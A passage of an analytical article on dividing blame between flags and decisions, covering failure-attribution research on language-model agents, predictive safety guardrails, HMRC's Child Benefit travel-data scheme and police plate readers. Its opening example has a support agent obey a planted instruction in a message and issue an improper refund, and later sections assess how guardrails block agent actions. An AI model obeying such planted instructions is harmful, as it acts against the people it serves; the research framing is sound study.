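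A language model may act differently each time it meets the same situation, so a single rerun proves little. *Causal Agent Replay* reruns a case many times and compares how often it ends badly. Its basic operation keeps the run up to a chosen step, then has the model redo that step and continue from there. For example, if a support agent reads a message containing a planted instruction and issues an improper refund, the tool has the agent make the refund decision again and counts how many reruns still end in a refund. The tool can also force a particular action or replace a tool's result. Replacing a tool's result comes closest to correcting a flag.

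Redrawing an early step also redraws every later one, so the tool reports the *latest* step at which redrawing still clearly changes the outcome.

One test used an artificial run of three steps that ends badly only if two particular steps both go wrong. The published figures imply that each of the two goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing both leaves a 9% chance of a bad ending, so together they account for 0.91 of the harm. Redrawing the first also redraws the second, so it removes 0.91 of the harm, while redrawing the second alone removes 0.70. These add up to 1.61, far more than the harm to be explained. The tool's Shapley estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for the third, close to the exact answer of 0.455 for each of the two.

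A flag and the decision on it are also two steps. If a caseworker might easily have decided otherwise, the latest-step rule attributes the harm to that decision, although the false flag was just as necessary. If the agency suspends on every flag, redrawing the decision never changes it, so the rule attributes the harm to the flag, however reckless the policy is. Redrawing a step measures whether it could easily have gone differently, so to test a consistently bad policy, the experimenter has to force a different action, as Sharma did.

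So far the evidence that the method works comes from small artificial examples with known answers, and its demonstrations used mock tools. The method doesn't cover real tools with side effects, because an action like issuing a refund can't be repeated 50 times for an experiment.

### Asking someone to name the failing step

Reading a log takes less work than rerunning a case, so researchers have tested whether language models can find the failing step from the log alone. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built Who&When, a benchmark of 184 annotated failures from the logs of 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together on a question. A *decisive error* is a step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and when several steps qualify, the earliest one counts.

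Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels and were unsure of 15% to 30% of them. The best automated methods had 53.5% accuracy in naming the responsible agent and 14.2% in naming the step. On a carefully hand-built system, the best accuracy for the step was under 9%. These figures date from May 2025, and the models tested included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which current models far outperform. *Causal Agent Replay* and Sharma still quoted the 14% in 2026 without measuring it again, so it is a poor guide to what a model could do now.

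The definition matters more here than the score. The experts judged from the log what a correction would have changed, without rerunning anything. The definition assumes that the steps after a corrected one also come out right. This assumption and the rule of taking the earliest error both shift blame to earlier steps. For a false flag followed by a careless suspension, Who&When would blame the flag, while the latest-step rule of *Causal Agent Replay* would blame the suspension.

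Experts also disagree when nobody asks them to settle on one answer. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every failing step in 289 logs from similar systems and wrote down what the agent should have done instead. They differed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. In one illustration, two analysts use different reference policies. One expects the agents to search the web first and blames a step that the other, who is happy for them to start by writing code, finds acceptable.

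The resulting benchmark, MP-Bench, keeps the experts' disagreement and ranks steps by the share of experts who marked them. Language models that answered several times picked many of the same steps as the experts and gave similar reasons. In and colleagues conclude that earlier scores were poor mostly because the benchmarks accepted only one answer. They may well be right, since Who&When would count a reasonable answer as wrong whenever its experts had settled on another. But only a rerun would show whether correcting a step that the models and experts both picked prevents the failure.

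### How much worse, and how much of the total

An error at one stage can make the next stage much less reliable and still account for little of the total harm. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) used a chain of language models to turn human reviews of scientific papers into reference answers for judging AI reviewers. An early stage sorts each comment by topic. When a paper's authors dispute a comment, a later stage decides whether the reviewer or the authors were right. Doctoral students checked the results for 50 papers.

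Measured by the number of words in the comments, the later stage was wrong 31.4% of the time when the sorting was right and 47.5% of the time when it was wrong. That looks like strong evidence for fixing the sorting. But the sorting was wrong for only 11% of the words:

errors with bad sorting = 11% × 47.5% = 5.2% of all words

errors with good sorting = 89% × 31.4% = 28.0% of all words

Only 16% of the later stage's errors occurred on badly sorted comments. Better sorting would prevent only some of these, because the later stage would still get 31.4% of those comments wrong. Correcting the sorting would remove the excess, which is 11% × 16 percentage points, or 1.8% of all words. This is about one error in twenty.

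If the sorting were wrong half the time and the two error rates stayed the same, 60% of the errors would occur in badly sorted cases, and fixing the sorting would remove 20% of all errors. An audit that reports only the rise in the error rate from 31% to 47% doesn't show how often the sorting is wrong, so readers can't work out how many errors fixing it would remove.

Nobody corrected the sorting and reran the later stage, so the comparison is between different comments. Deng and colleagues suspect that some papers are harder than others. The later stage got every comment right for 48% of the papers and every comment wrong for 18%. If hard papers cause mistakes at both stages, better sorting would remove even fewer than one error in twenty.

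### Catching an error and putting it right

Designers can also leave the first stage unchanged and add a check after it. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested this on four language-model agents that extract figures from company filings, analyse them, write a report and review it. They planted 346 false figures straight after the first agent. With no checks, 60.7% of these survived into the final report. A program that compared numbers with reference values cut this to 58.4% when it ran only at the end, and to 16.2% when it ran after every agent. The check after the first agent caught 75.4% of the false figures.

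Singh and Pawar conclude that timing matters more than the quality of the check, but their comparison also changed whether flags could lead to action. The early checks sent corrections to the next agent, while the final check had no agent to send them to.

In the early checks, a decision stage also failed on correct flags. Only one of the 266 interventions rejected a correct value, a positive predictive value of 99.6%, but in 87 the next agent removed the false figure without adding the right one, which left a gap in the report.

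Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, measure error detection and correction separately in language models that revise their answers after seeing other models' answers or reviewing their own. They count an error as "detected" whenever the answer changes. Depending on the model and the test, about 1% to 22% of answers changed, and 53% to 94% of the changed answers were wrong. They therefore argue that extra rounds of checking can't be expected to raise accuracy unless the models get better at correcting.

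When several copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 debated competition mathematics problems, 84% of the changed answers were wrong, but accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. Checking does harm when it changes a right answer to a wrong one, and Nilayam and colleagues say that fewer than 2% of changes started from a right answer. Almost all the wrong changes therefore replaced answers that were already wrong, which did no extra harm.

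That is hard to reconcile with their other results. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 changed 21.7% of its answers on review, and 34% of the changed answers ended up right. If nearly all the changed answers had been wrong at first, accuracy would have risen by about 7 percentage points, but it fell by 2. Unless many of the revised answers became unreadable, the review turned many right answers wrong. Any estimate of the harm from false flags needs a separate count of these answers, as in the formula that Polat and colleagues used for chemical facts.

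The models in both studies are old by now, and newer ones may make better use of a correction.

### Better forecasts for a guardrail

A predictive guardrail forecasts the consequences of an agent's next action before the agent takes it. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such guardrails in November 2026 with four models. In one version, the agent can request a forecast and then decide what to do. In the other, the guardrail checks each action, blocks it if the forecast is bad, and asks the agent for a different one.

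On simulated office tasks, optional forecasts raised the safety score for two models and lowered it for the other two. Agents that asked for a forecast usually changed their next action, but by the study's measure they turned an unsafe action into a safe one at most 20% of the time. Blocking raised the score for all four models, by 3 to 10 points out of 100, and used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). On simulated household tasks, blocking made one model much better at finishing tasks safely and the other three slightly or clearly worse.

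The researchers then altered the feedback that the blocking guardrail gave, keeping the agent the same. One of the changes was close to a perfect repair of the flag. Before each action, the guardrail ran it in a separate copy of the environment and reported what had happened. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba:

| Feedback to the agent | Safety score | Task completion score |
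|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Ordinary forecasts | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Forecasts with irrelevant explanations | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Forecasts reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Tested outcomes instead of forecasts | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Replacing forecasts with tested outcomes did not improve the safety score. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the agent, which they say fails to carry good information into its later decisions. The results also fit another explanation, that the repair corrected the part of identification that needed it least. The test covers only the action the agent is about to take, where forecasts were already most accurate, and several models missed far more risks when they had to look further ahead. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a test that ran several steps ahead.

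Zhao and colleagues also take the good score with irrelevant explanations as a sign that agents ignore what forecasts mean. But in that condition they kept the forecast's verdict, risky or not. They replaced the explanation with unrelated text and removed the risk score, the policy information and the suggested actions. The guardrail could still block risky actions, and the agent had less help in finding a safe way to finish the task.

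The reversed forecasts show how the score can mislead. A guardrail that treats safe actions as risky blocks most of what an agent tries to do, and an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. In the benefits example, ignoring every flag would eliminate wrongful suspensions but miss all 1,000 frauds. An experiment that counts only one kind of harm can therefore make a repair look beneficial when it has only replaced one kind of harm with another.

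### From a replay to a working system

Most of these experiments repair a stage completely, which no operator can do. In the benefits example, perfect flags would save 21,800 and phone calls would save 12,060, so the detector looks like the better stage to improve. But a more realistic detector, with half the false-positive rate, would raise 990 false flags instead of 1,980 and save 9,900, less than the phone calls would. An experimenter can avoid this distortion by replaying each case with an improvement the operator could actually make.

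A replay also assumes that the second stage would treat better flags just as it treated the old ones. Software with a fixed rule will, but people may change how they respond, as the nurses did when they stopped trusting the sepsis alerts. If an agency halved its false flags, caseworkers might check the remaining ones less carefully, and some of the gain would disappear.

Human decisions are also hard to rerun, because a caseworker who sees the same file twice remembers it. An agency could instead randomly assign different caseworkers to see the same file with or without the flag. The difference in their decisions would measure the flag's effect on the group, but not on any one caseworker.

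An experiment with planted faults measures what a fault does when it occurs, but the experimenter chooses how often it occurs. To estimate a fault's share of real harm, an auditor has to combine the effect measured in the experiment with a count of the fault's occurrences in the system's own records. Where no one can replay the cases, the closest substitute is a system whose operator changed one stage and kept the other.

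## One benefit-fraud scheme run in three versions

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), has run one such system in three versions since 2024. It uses travel records to look for people who have moved abroad but still claim Child Benefit, a weekly payment to parents. HMRC substantially changed the rule for acting on a match between versions. It also changed how it matched records, so the comparison is less clean than a planned experiment would be, but the outcomes of thousands of cases are public.

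About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit, and with a few exceptions they must live in the UK. In 2026–27 the benefit pays £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. Parents don't have to reconfirm their claim until the child turns 16, so a family that emigrates without telling HMRC can keep receiving money for years. HMRC estimated that fraud and error of all kinds in the benefit cost £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of spending, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending.

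The scheme involves no machine learning, but it has the same structure described so far. HMRC sends claimants' names, dates of birth and addresses to the Home Office, the interior ministry, which compares them with airline passenger records and returns the claimants who seem to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more. HMRC staff then decide what to do. A match is a flag, a true target is a claimant who has lost the right to the benefit by moving away, and the decision policy is everything HMRC does between receiving a match and stopping a payment. HMRC told the auditor that its staff suspended payments by hand, but in the first rollout they suspended payments to every claimant they opened an enquiry into, so the manual step was not much of a check.

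### Where the false matches came from

Airlines send passengers' details to the Home Office before departure, so the records include people who then missed or cancelled their flight. The UK does not collect border control data on people leaving, and the data on arrivals are not on the systems the Home Office uses for sharing. The pilot and the first rollout used only flight records, so someone who flew out and came back by ferry, through the Channel Tunnel or across the Irish land border appeared to have left for good.

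One Belfast mother flew to Italy for a short break and came home through Dublin, according to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*. HMRC wrote that it had no record of her return and had stopped her benefit.

The Home Office also searched a longer period in the first rollout, looking for absences over the previous five years instead of the previous 12 months as in the pilot. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout had started, because the share of claimants matched was about the same as before. The longer period brought in absences that had ended years earlier, including some from before the child in question was born. Other matches came from travel records that were wrong or belonged to someone else.

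The Detail also describes a father from Staines-upon-Thames who lost his benefit in 2025 over a five-day holiday in Vienna in 2023. He flew both ways through Heathrow and worked at Tesco. Any one of three safeguards would probably have prevented the loss. A one-year search would have left out the trip, a check of his payroll record would probably have shown his wages, and a letter before the suspension would have let him respond.

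### The pilot

The pilot ran from March to December 2024 on 200,000 claimants chosen at random. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches, and HMRC dropped 79 of them for reasons such as the claimant having died or being a government employee posted abroad. Experienced staff then looked up the remaining 4,183 people in PAYE, the payroll tax system, and dropped 527 who seemed to have kept a job in the UK. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656, suspended their payments immediately and asked them for proof of residence. It found 2,245 ineligible and 1,411 eligible.

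So 1,938 of the 4,183 matches were wrong:

false-match rate = 1,938 ÷ (200,000 − 2,245) ≈ 1%

PPV = 2,245 ÷ 4,183 ≈ 54%

The matching was fairly good. A match multiplied the odds that a claimant was ineligible by about 100 if the matching caught every ineligible claimant, and by about 50 if it caught half of them. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because nobody investigated the other 195,738 claimants. But only about 1% of the sample was found ineligible, so a 1% false-match rate was enough to make nearly half the matches wrong.

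HMRC considered the pilot a success. It found ineligibility in 61% of the enquiries it opened, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks, and took this as support for suspending payments immediately. The other 39% were 1,411 families who were entitled to the money and temporarily lost it. HMRC presented the results to the board that oversees such data sharing in April 2025, four months before the rollout. If the pilot's share of false matches held for the 23,794 people HMRC went on to investigate, about 11,000 of them were eligible. HMRC's assessment was that eligible people would face a "small additional administrational burden".

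### The first rollout

HMRC restarted the scheme in August 2025 with a different procedure. It had planned to use staff with compliance experience, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. Payroll records take some judgement to read, because a gap in pay or an overseas employer can be misleading. HMRC thought this was too hard for the temporary staff and moved the payroll check to the end of the enquiry. Operational staff made that decision at a workshop in May 2025, and an internal audit later found that nobody senior had examined the risk.

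HMRC kept the pilot's rule of suspending payments before asking any questions. For people whose trip had been to a country in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), it lengthened the letter from the pilot's six pages to 14, with more than 70 questions. HMRC believes that most claimants received this version, which it had never tested. Recipients had to supply travel tickets, three months of bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary of medical records.

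The scheme opened 200 to 400 enquiries a week until mid-September and then grew quickly. By mid-October the phone calls and letters from members of Parliament had shown that something was wrong. The auditor credits HMRC for making its changes within two to four weeks, but those were the scheme's busiest weeks. About two in five of the 23,794 suspensions date from the fortnight that began on 13 October.

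HMRC then stopped opening cases. It ran a simplified payroll check on the people it had already suspended, and by mid-November had restored 5,327 payments. It let others confirm by telephone, without documents, that they still lived in the UK, and gave everyone four more weeks to reply.

HMRC had closed about 23,700 of the cases by 27 July 2026, its chief executive told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter of 2 September (Marks, 2026). It had found about 14,400 of the claimants eligible and 9,300 ineligible, a PPV of 39%. The late payroll check had cleared 5,327 of the eligible claimants. The pilot's procedure would not have protected the other 9,100 or so, because it too suspended payments before questioning claimants. The National Audit Office wrote in its press release that HMRC had suspended over 8,000 eligible claimants without warning. That figure appears to leave out the 5,327,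 who had no warning either.

In Northern Ireland, HMRC opened 826 enquiries and found 744 of the people (90%) eligible, compared with about 60% in the rest of the UK. The decision rule was the same everywhere, so the difference must come mainly from the matching, and the Dublin route explains it well. The land border got much of the attention, but these 744 people account for only about 5% of all the wrongful suspensions.

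Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told the Treasury Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026) that the pilot had not exposed the border problem because it had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland. This is not very convincing. Fewer than half of the pilot's matches were eligible overall, so if nine in ten of the Northern Ireland cases had also been eligible, anyone who broke the results down by region would have seen the difference, even with only 140 cases.

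### Asking first

HMRC relaunched the scheme in March 2026. Staff check payroll records before opening an enquiry. The Home Office data now include ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys, and HMRC leaves out people in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland and children born after the absence. Claimants get a letter and have a month to reply while payments continue. HMRC suspends payments only if they don't reply, and then waits another month before deciding.

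By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under these rules and closed about 650. Almost half of the claimants in the closed enquiries were ineligible. Marks compares this with 39% in the first rollout and concludes that the scheme still finds many ineligible claims. The two figures are not directly comparable because, as the letter acknowledges, the first rollout included people whom the payroll check would now remove at the start. Without them, the first rollout's figure is about 51%.

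| | Pilot | First rollout | Relaunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journeys covered | Flights | Flights | Flights, ferries, Channel Tunnel |
| Payroll check | Before an enquiry | After suspension | Before an enquiry |
| Payments stop | At once | At once | After a month without a reply |
| Ineligible, of all matches investigated | 54% | 39% | Not published |
| Ineligible, of those the payroll check did not clear | 61% | 51% | Almost half |

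There is no sign yet that the matches that remain after the payroll check are more reliable than they were in 2025. That may change, because in the first rollout eligible people's cases closed soonest and the share of ineligible ones rose later. The improvement so far is that most of the wrongly matched half should now keep their money while they answer a letter. HMRC has not published how many eligible people miss the deadline and lose their payments.

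### Dividing the 14,400 wrongful suspensions

Suppose the harm to divide is the first rollout's 14,400 wrongful suspensions, each counted equally. The two repairs overlap, as in the benefits example, so the division depends on which repair comes first.

If the matching is fixed first, the Home Office flags only people who have really left, HMRC's rule suspends nobody's benefit wrongly, and all 14,400 are attributed to identification. This assumes travel records that nobody could have supplied in 2025.

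If the policy is repaired first, the matches stay the same and the result depends on which policy replaces the old one. One option is the pilot's rule, which required a payroll check before suspension and then suspended people immediately. It would have spared about 5,300 people, leaving 9,100 whose harm is attributed to the matching. This assumes that staff could have done the checks in time. It may also overstate the check's effect a little, since the auditor notes that the late check in the rollout was looser than the pilot's. The check caught 27% of the false matches in the pilot and 37% in the rollout.

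The other candidate is the relaunch's rule, under which eligible people lose their payments only if they fail to reply in time. No one has counted how many of the 14,400 would have done so. As a rough guide, about 1,600 of them were still waiting for confirmation at the end of December 2025, two months after HMRC stopped opening cases. If the same number had missed the deadline, policy would account for 12,800 and identification for 1,600. This estimate is probably optimistic because it assumes that people answer a polite first letter as readily as one that says their money has stopped.

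| Reference policy | Order of repair | Identification | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll check, then suspend | Matching first | 14,400 | 0 |
| | Policy first | 9,100 | 5,300 |
| | Average | 11,750 | 2,650 |
| Payroll check, ask, then suspend | Matching first | 14,400 | 0 |
| | Policy first | 1,600 | 12,800 |
| | Average | 8,000 | 6,400 |

The fairest figures for judging HMRC seem to be those calculated by repairing the policy first, with the relaunch's rule as the reference. The Home Office had warned that travel data alone could not establish whether someone lived in the UK, and the pilot had shown that nearly half the matches were wrong. HMRC already had the payroll records and everything it needed in 2025 to ask claimants before suspending payments. On that basis, nearly nine in ten of the wrongful suspensions came from the decision rule. The main reason to doubt this choice of figures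 is the five-year search, which HMRC didn't know about when it settled the rule. This reasoning doesn't apply to a temporary caseworker, who could not have chosen a different procedure.

Even if the matches had been as accurate as the pilot's, 46% of which were wrong, HMRC would still have suspended about 11,000 eligible people. That is 3,400 fewer than it did, a smaller reduction than from the payroll check alone.

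### How far to trust the labels

All these figures depend on HMRC's findings about who was eligible, and the findings moved a long way while the flags stayed the same. Marks's letter gives them month by month:

| | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open | Ineligible, of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | 27% |
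| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

People who still lived in the UK and wanted their money back answered quickly, so their cases closed first. People who had emigrated often had no reason to answer. HMRC ended the payments of those who didn't and counted them as ineligible by default. In January, Marks told the Treasury Committee about 5,600 people who had answered neither letters nor calls and were "deemed to have left the country". Only 1,109 people, about 5%, had been confirmed as non-compliant by then, and the committee's chair took this to be the share of fraudulent claims. Marks replied that the figure would probably settle between 30% and 50%, which it did.

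Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) reports that HMRC later found recording errors in these early counts, which had included cases it never opened. The number of eligible claimants announced in January was corrected from 17,048 to 12,800 for the same date, and the number of cases in Northern Ireland rose from 346 to about 800.

Many of the people who never replied have surely moved abroad, but others may have moved house, missed the letter or given up on the form. HMRC eventually found about 1,600 of the 10,000 cases still open at the end of December eligible, and the count of ineligible claimants has fallen by 300 since February as people asked HMRC to reconsider. HMRC has not published how many of the 9,300 still counted as ineligible never answered. Any eligible person among them has lost the benefit altogether, the worst outcome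 in the scheme, but is recorded in the figures as a success.

Mistakes in the other direction are likely too. Marks described the telephone confirmations as "a very high-trust model", in which HMRC restored payments after a call or any other contact, so some of the people it cleared may live abroad. HMRC gives this as the reason the first rollout found fewer ineligible claimants than the pilot, and the auditor agrees that phone confirmation probably lowered the standard of evidence. If so, part of the fall from 54% to 39% comes from a change in how cases were labelled rather than from the five-year search.

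If one in five of the 8,300 people found ineligible after December were really eligible, there would be about 16,100 wrongful suspensions and the PPV would be 32%. If instead one in five of the 9,100 people cleared by something other than the payroll check had really left, there would be about 12,600 wrongful suspensions and the PPV would be 47%. One in five is only an illustration in both cases, because nobody knows the true fractions.

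In January a Treasury minister also told Parliament that HMRC could not completely separate the eligible claimants its payroll check had cleared from those who had sent evidence (Tomlinson, 2026, *Child Benefit*). The auditor's later figure of 5,327 comes from HMRC's unaudited records, so the 5,300 in the division above is approximate. In another answer that day, the minister said that HMRC keeps no breakdown of the kinds of error and fraud it found. A claimant who never left the UK may be ineligible for some other reason, for example because a teenager has left school, and the travel match then appears correct by chance.

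### HMRC's defence and the auditor's reply

HMRC has a serious case for the scheme. It estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million gross. From the pilot, it projected savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for each £1 spent, while the government usually expects at least £3 from this kind of work. Enquiries would reach fewer than 1% of recipients, and the alternative was to make every family reconfirm its claim periodically. HMRC apologised, and it restored and backdated payments to those it found eligible. Complaints stayed low, and by April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

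The auditor accepts that the scheme saved money and encourages HMRC to keep trying new methods. But the auditor's head, Gareth Davies, said HMRC had failed to "strike the right balance" between catching fraud and protecting claimants. According to the report, the rollout suspended more eligible people than it needed to, took more effort than planned and damaged public trust. Low compensation is weak evidence that little harm was done, because people had to show a loss or distress to get any. HMRC could not tell the auditor how long, on average, eligible families had waited for their money.

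HMRC calculated the 14:1 ratio before the first rollout and included savings from some smaller Child Benefit checks. The ratio counts only HMRC's spending as a cost, so it leaves out what a family loses when it goes a month without the benefit. HMRC had expected to save £128 million in the first year. Marks now expects the five-year savings to be below the £350 million the government announced, and HMRC has not yet updated its costs.

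Even if the ratio were right, it would justify the matching much better than it justifies suspending payments first. The auditor's figures imply an average of 1.7 children per family, or about £171 a month at 2026–27 rates. Paying the 9,300 ineligible claimants for one more month while asking them for evidence would have cost roughly £1.6 million, less than 3% of the £60 million, and HMRC could have tried to recover it. Suspending first withheld about £2.5 million a month from the 14,400 claimants who were entitled to it. That would make sense only if HMRC considered a pound wrongly withheld from a family less than two thirds as bad as a pound wrongly paid out.

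To make up for the lower savings, Marks's letter proposes that the Home Office search a longer period for absences, this time leaving out those that ended before the claim began. Including more old absences would probably produce more false matches. Under the new rule, most of the people wrongly matched would get a letter and a month to answer it.

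## Police plate and face matching, with and without a check

Police number-plate readers are similar to HMRC's travel match. Cameras on poles or in patrol cars photograph passing traffic, and software reads each plate and compares it with a *hot list*, a file of plates that police have linked to stolen cars and other crimes. A match raises an alert, and officers decide whether to stop the car. In California, Roseville has published a count of wrong alerts caused by misread plates, and Los Angeles has published a count of wrong alerts for cars that were on the list but no longer stolen.

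### Misread plates in Roseville

The Roseville Police Department uses cameras from Flock Safety, the leading American supplier. In 2023 and 2024, it reviewed 1,427 alerts about stolen cars and cars linked to felonies, and the software had misread the plate in 1,011 of them, or 71%. Police say none of these misreads led to a stop or an arrest. The software mistook 2s for 3s and Ns for Vs, according to Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time*. It also read the 9 on one man's plate as an 8 at least six times, TechSpot reports, so the 1,011 misreads involved fewer than 1,011 drivers.

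Roseville requires several checks before a stop. A dispatcher compares the photograph with the listed plate and asks the force that listed it whether the car is still wanted. If officers find the car, they read the plate themselves and repeat it to the dispatcher. Comparing the photograph with the listed plate catches misreads, while contacting the other force catches outdated records, a type of label error that looking at the plate would not reveal.

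California does not require officers to verify alerts, so Roseville could have let them act on the alert alone. With 29% of alerts correct, that would have made sense only if letting a wanted car go were at least 2.4 times as harmful as stopping an innocent driver. There were about two alerts a day to check.

### How an accurate reader can be wrong most of the time

Flock says its cameras read more than 96% of characters correctly in optimal conditions. A standard Californian plate has seven characters. If the software reads each correctly 96% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole plate right 0.96⁷ ≈ 75% of the time.

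Most misreads do no harm, because the wrong string isn't on the hot list either. Suppose that one misread in 1,000 happens to match a listed plate. This figure is invented, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow:

false-alert rate per car = 25% × 0.1% = 0.025%

One innocent car in 4,000 would raise an alert, a far lower false-positive rate than most of the benchmarked detectors had. At that rate, whether most alerts are right depends on how many cars the cameras scan for each wanted one.

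| Cars scanned per wanted car | PPV if 96% of characters are right | PPV if 99% are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 93% |
| 5,000 | 38% | 73% |
| 50,000 | 6% | 22% |

Roseville's PPV of 29% would fit about one wanted car in every 7,300. But the last column shows that rarity is only part of the explanation. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) also reports Flock's claim that its cameras accurately capture 93% of plates, which works out to about 99% of characters. If Roseville's cameras read 96% of characters correctly, raising that to 99% would have lifted the PPV from 29% to about 65%. This holds for any hot list size and any share of wanted cars, provided that a misread is as likely to match a listed plate as before.

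The Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader Audit Report* (2025) covers three quarters of a trial in the city. Police estimated that they had scanned about 75 million plates. The auditor reports 13,122 matches, 286 stops or attempted stops, and 165 arrests, or one arrest for every 455,000 scans. The same cars pass the cameras every day, and a patrol car may scan the vehicle in front of it many times, so this ratio doesn't show how many cars there are for each wanted car.

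Some false alerts come from the system's settings rather than a misread plate. Schneier (2026), in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, quotes Flock's explanation of an alert that matched a car with the plate 34 10 DTM to a listed plate, 34 DTM. Flock says its system would have raised the alert even if the camera had read the "10", because police often have only part of a plate and want to hear about near matches. Flock trains officers to compare the two plates. The police therefore choose to get more flags, a smaller share of them correct, much as the hiring company did when it chose a cutoff.

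### The vendor's reply and the city's

Flock blames Roseville's installation. The city had older hardware, and its cameras were higher up and further from the traffic than the company recommends. They also photographed only the backs of cars, at the city's request, to avoid recording people's faces. Flock says performance there has since improved significantly, which the police dispute.

The city is keeping the cameras, which it says have helped solve crimes that might otherwise have gone unsolved (Carscoops, 2026). The police point out that the 71% figure applies to automatic alerts, not to searches in which officers look up where a car has been.

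If Flock is right about the installation, some of the identification error came from a decision the city made to protect privacy, so attributing the misreads to identification isn't the same as blaming the vendor. Checking every alert at a standard Flock installation, as Roseville checked its own, would settle the argument. Flock's published figure is based on user reports instead. The company says that users flag only nine alerts in a million as inaccurate, a claim that Security Management, a trade magazine, could not verify. At that rate, it would take about 112 million alerts to produce Roseville's 1,011 misreads. It seems much more likely that few officers report wrong alerts.

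### Correct readings of wrong records in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, in *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), examined alerts from the cameras inside patrol cars in August and September 2025. All the department's cameras together read 210,568,103 plates in those two months. The in-car cameras raised about 50,180 alerts, many of them duplicates, on 5,911 different plates. Officers recovered 337 stolen cars, and 68 stops led to 74 arrests. In 46 of those stops they used high-risk tactics, which generally means calling for backup, drawing weapons and ordering people out of the car.

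In another 161 alerts, officers confirmed that the camera had read the plate correctly, but further investigation showed the car was not stolen. The inspector general blames late updates to the hot list, for example when a plate stays on it after the owner has the car back.

404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reported that police had pulled over 161 innocent people, and TechSpot repeated the claim. The inspector general's review doesn't establish this, because it counts alerts that officers investigated without recording how many of the 161 drivers they stopped. 404 Media also writes that officers often fail to verify alerts, but the review has no count of skipped checks. It does record a weak rule, under which officers "shall attempt to verify" a record before a stop.

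The inspector general acknowledges that the review's figures are uncertain in other ways. The in-car software enters "no action taken" whenever an officer selects nothing, and 4,575 alerts carry that entry. Several officers at one scene may record different outcomes, and the categories add up to more than 5,911. Among alerts with a clear outcome, 28% to 32% concerned cars that weren't stolen, depending on whether the arrests overlap with the recoveries. That is close to the share in Oak Park, Illinois, where the Institute for Justice found that typically a third or more of the stops prompted by Flock alerts ended with police releasing the driver because of data problems.

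The Los Angeles officers did check the plate against the reading, which can catch a misread but not a stale record. Looking the car up on the patrol car's computer may not help, because the stale entry could appear there too. Roseville's call to the force that listed the car is a better check, although it will fail if the owner found the car and told nobody.

The Los Angeles police replied that such errors generally come from delays by other forces or by owners, which are outside their control. This may be true of many of the 161. But the department has its own unit, staffed around the clock, to add and remove its stolen-car listings, and the review doesn't break the 161 down by who listed them.

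The department let its Flock contract expire after the review, and 404 Media attributes this partly to the 161 cases. Those alerts came through software from a different company, Axon, and the cameras had read the plates correctly. Dropping Flock could not have prevented these errors, though it may have been sensible on privacy grounds, which the review discusses at length. In October the city council delayed an agreement for hundreds more plate readers, according to *LAPD's ALPR Pilot Program Put On Hold by City Council* (2026).

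### Dividing the harm in the two cities

Roseville's misreads led to no recorded wrongful stops, so by that measure neither perfect cameras nor a better rule could reduce the harm. If the police had stopped every car on an alert, they would have made up to 1,011 wrongful stops. The formula for false-flag harm multiplies the large number of false flags by the chance that one leads to a stop, which here is roughly zero.

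The misreads still take up dispatchers' time, and staff who see seven wrong alerts in ten may start to look less carefully, as the nurses did with the sepsis tool. The zero also depends on the check working every time. In February 2026 officers in Sherwood, Arkansas, held a couple at gunpoint, with their six-week-old baby in the back of the car, because a Flock camera had misread their plate, the same kind of error as in Roseville.

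A wrongful stop in Los Angeles required both a record that nobody had cleared and a rule that let officers act without asking the force that made the record. If the records are corrected first, all of these stops disappear, so all of the harm is attributed to identification. If the department instead introduces Roseville's call first, and the call catches 80% of the stale records (the figure used for the benefits agency's phone calls), then 80% of the harm is attributed to policy and 20% to identification. The Shapley average of the two orders is 60% identification and 40% policy. Nobody knows the true catch rate or the number of wrongful stops.

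Calling would probably have been practical, because officers took recorded action on at most about 1,300 plates in the two months, or 22 a day across the city. But some of those cars were moving, and an officer who waits for an answer may lose a real thief.

The Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing two cities over their plate readers, found 27 cases since 2018 in which police wrongly stopped, detained or jailed motorists after plate-reader errors. About a third involved machine error, and the rest involved human error, such as officers entering the wrong plate or misinterpreting the data. In nearly two thirds of the cases, officers pointed guns at people before realising the mistake.

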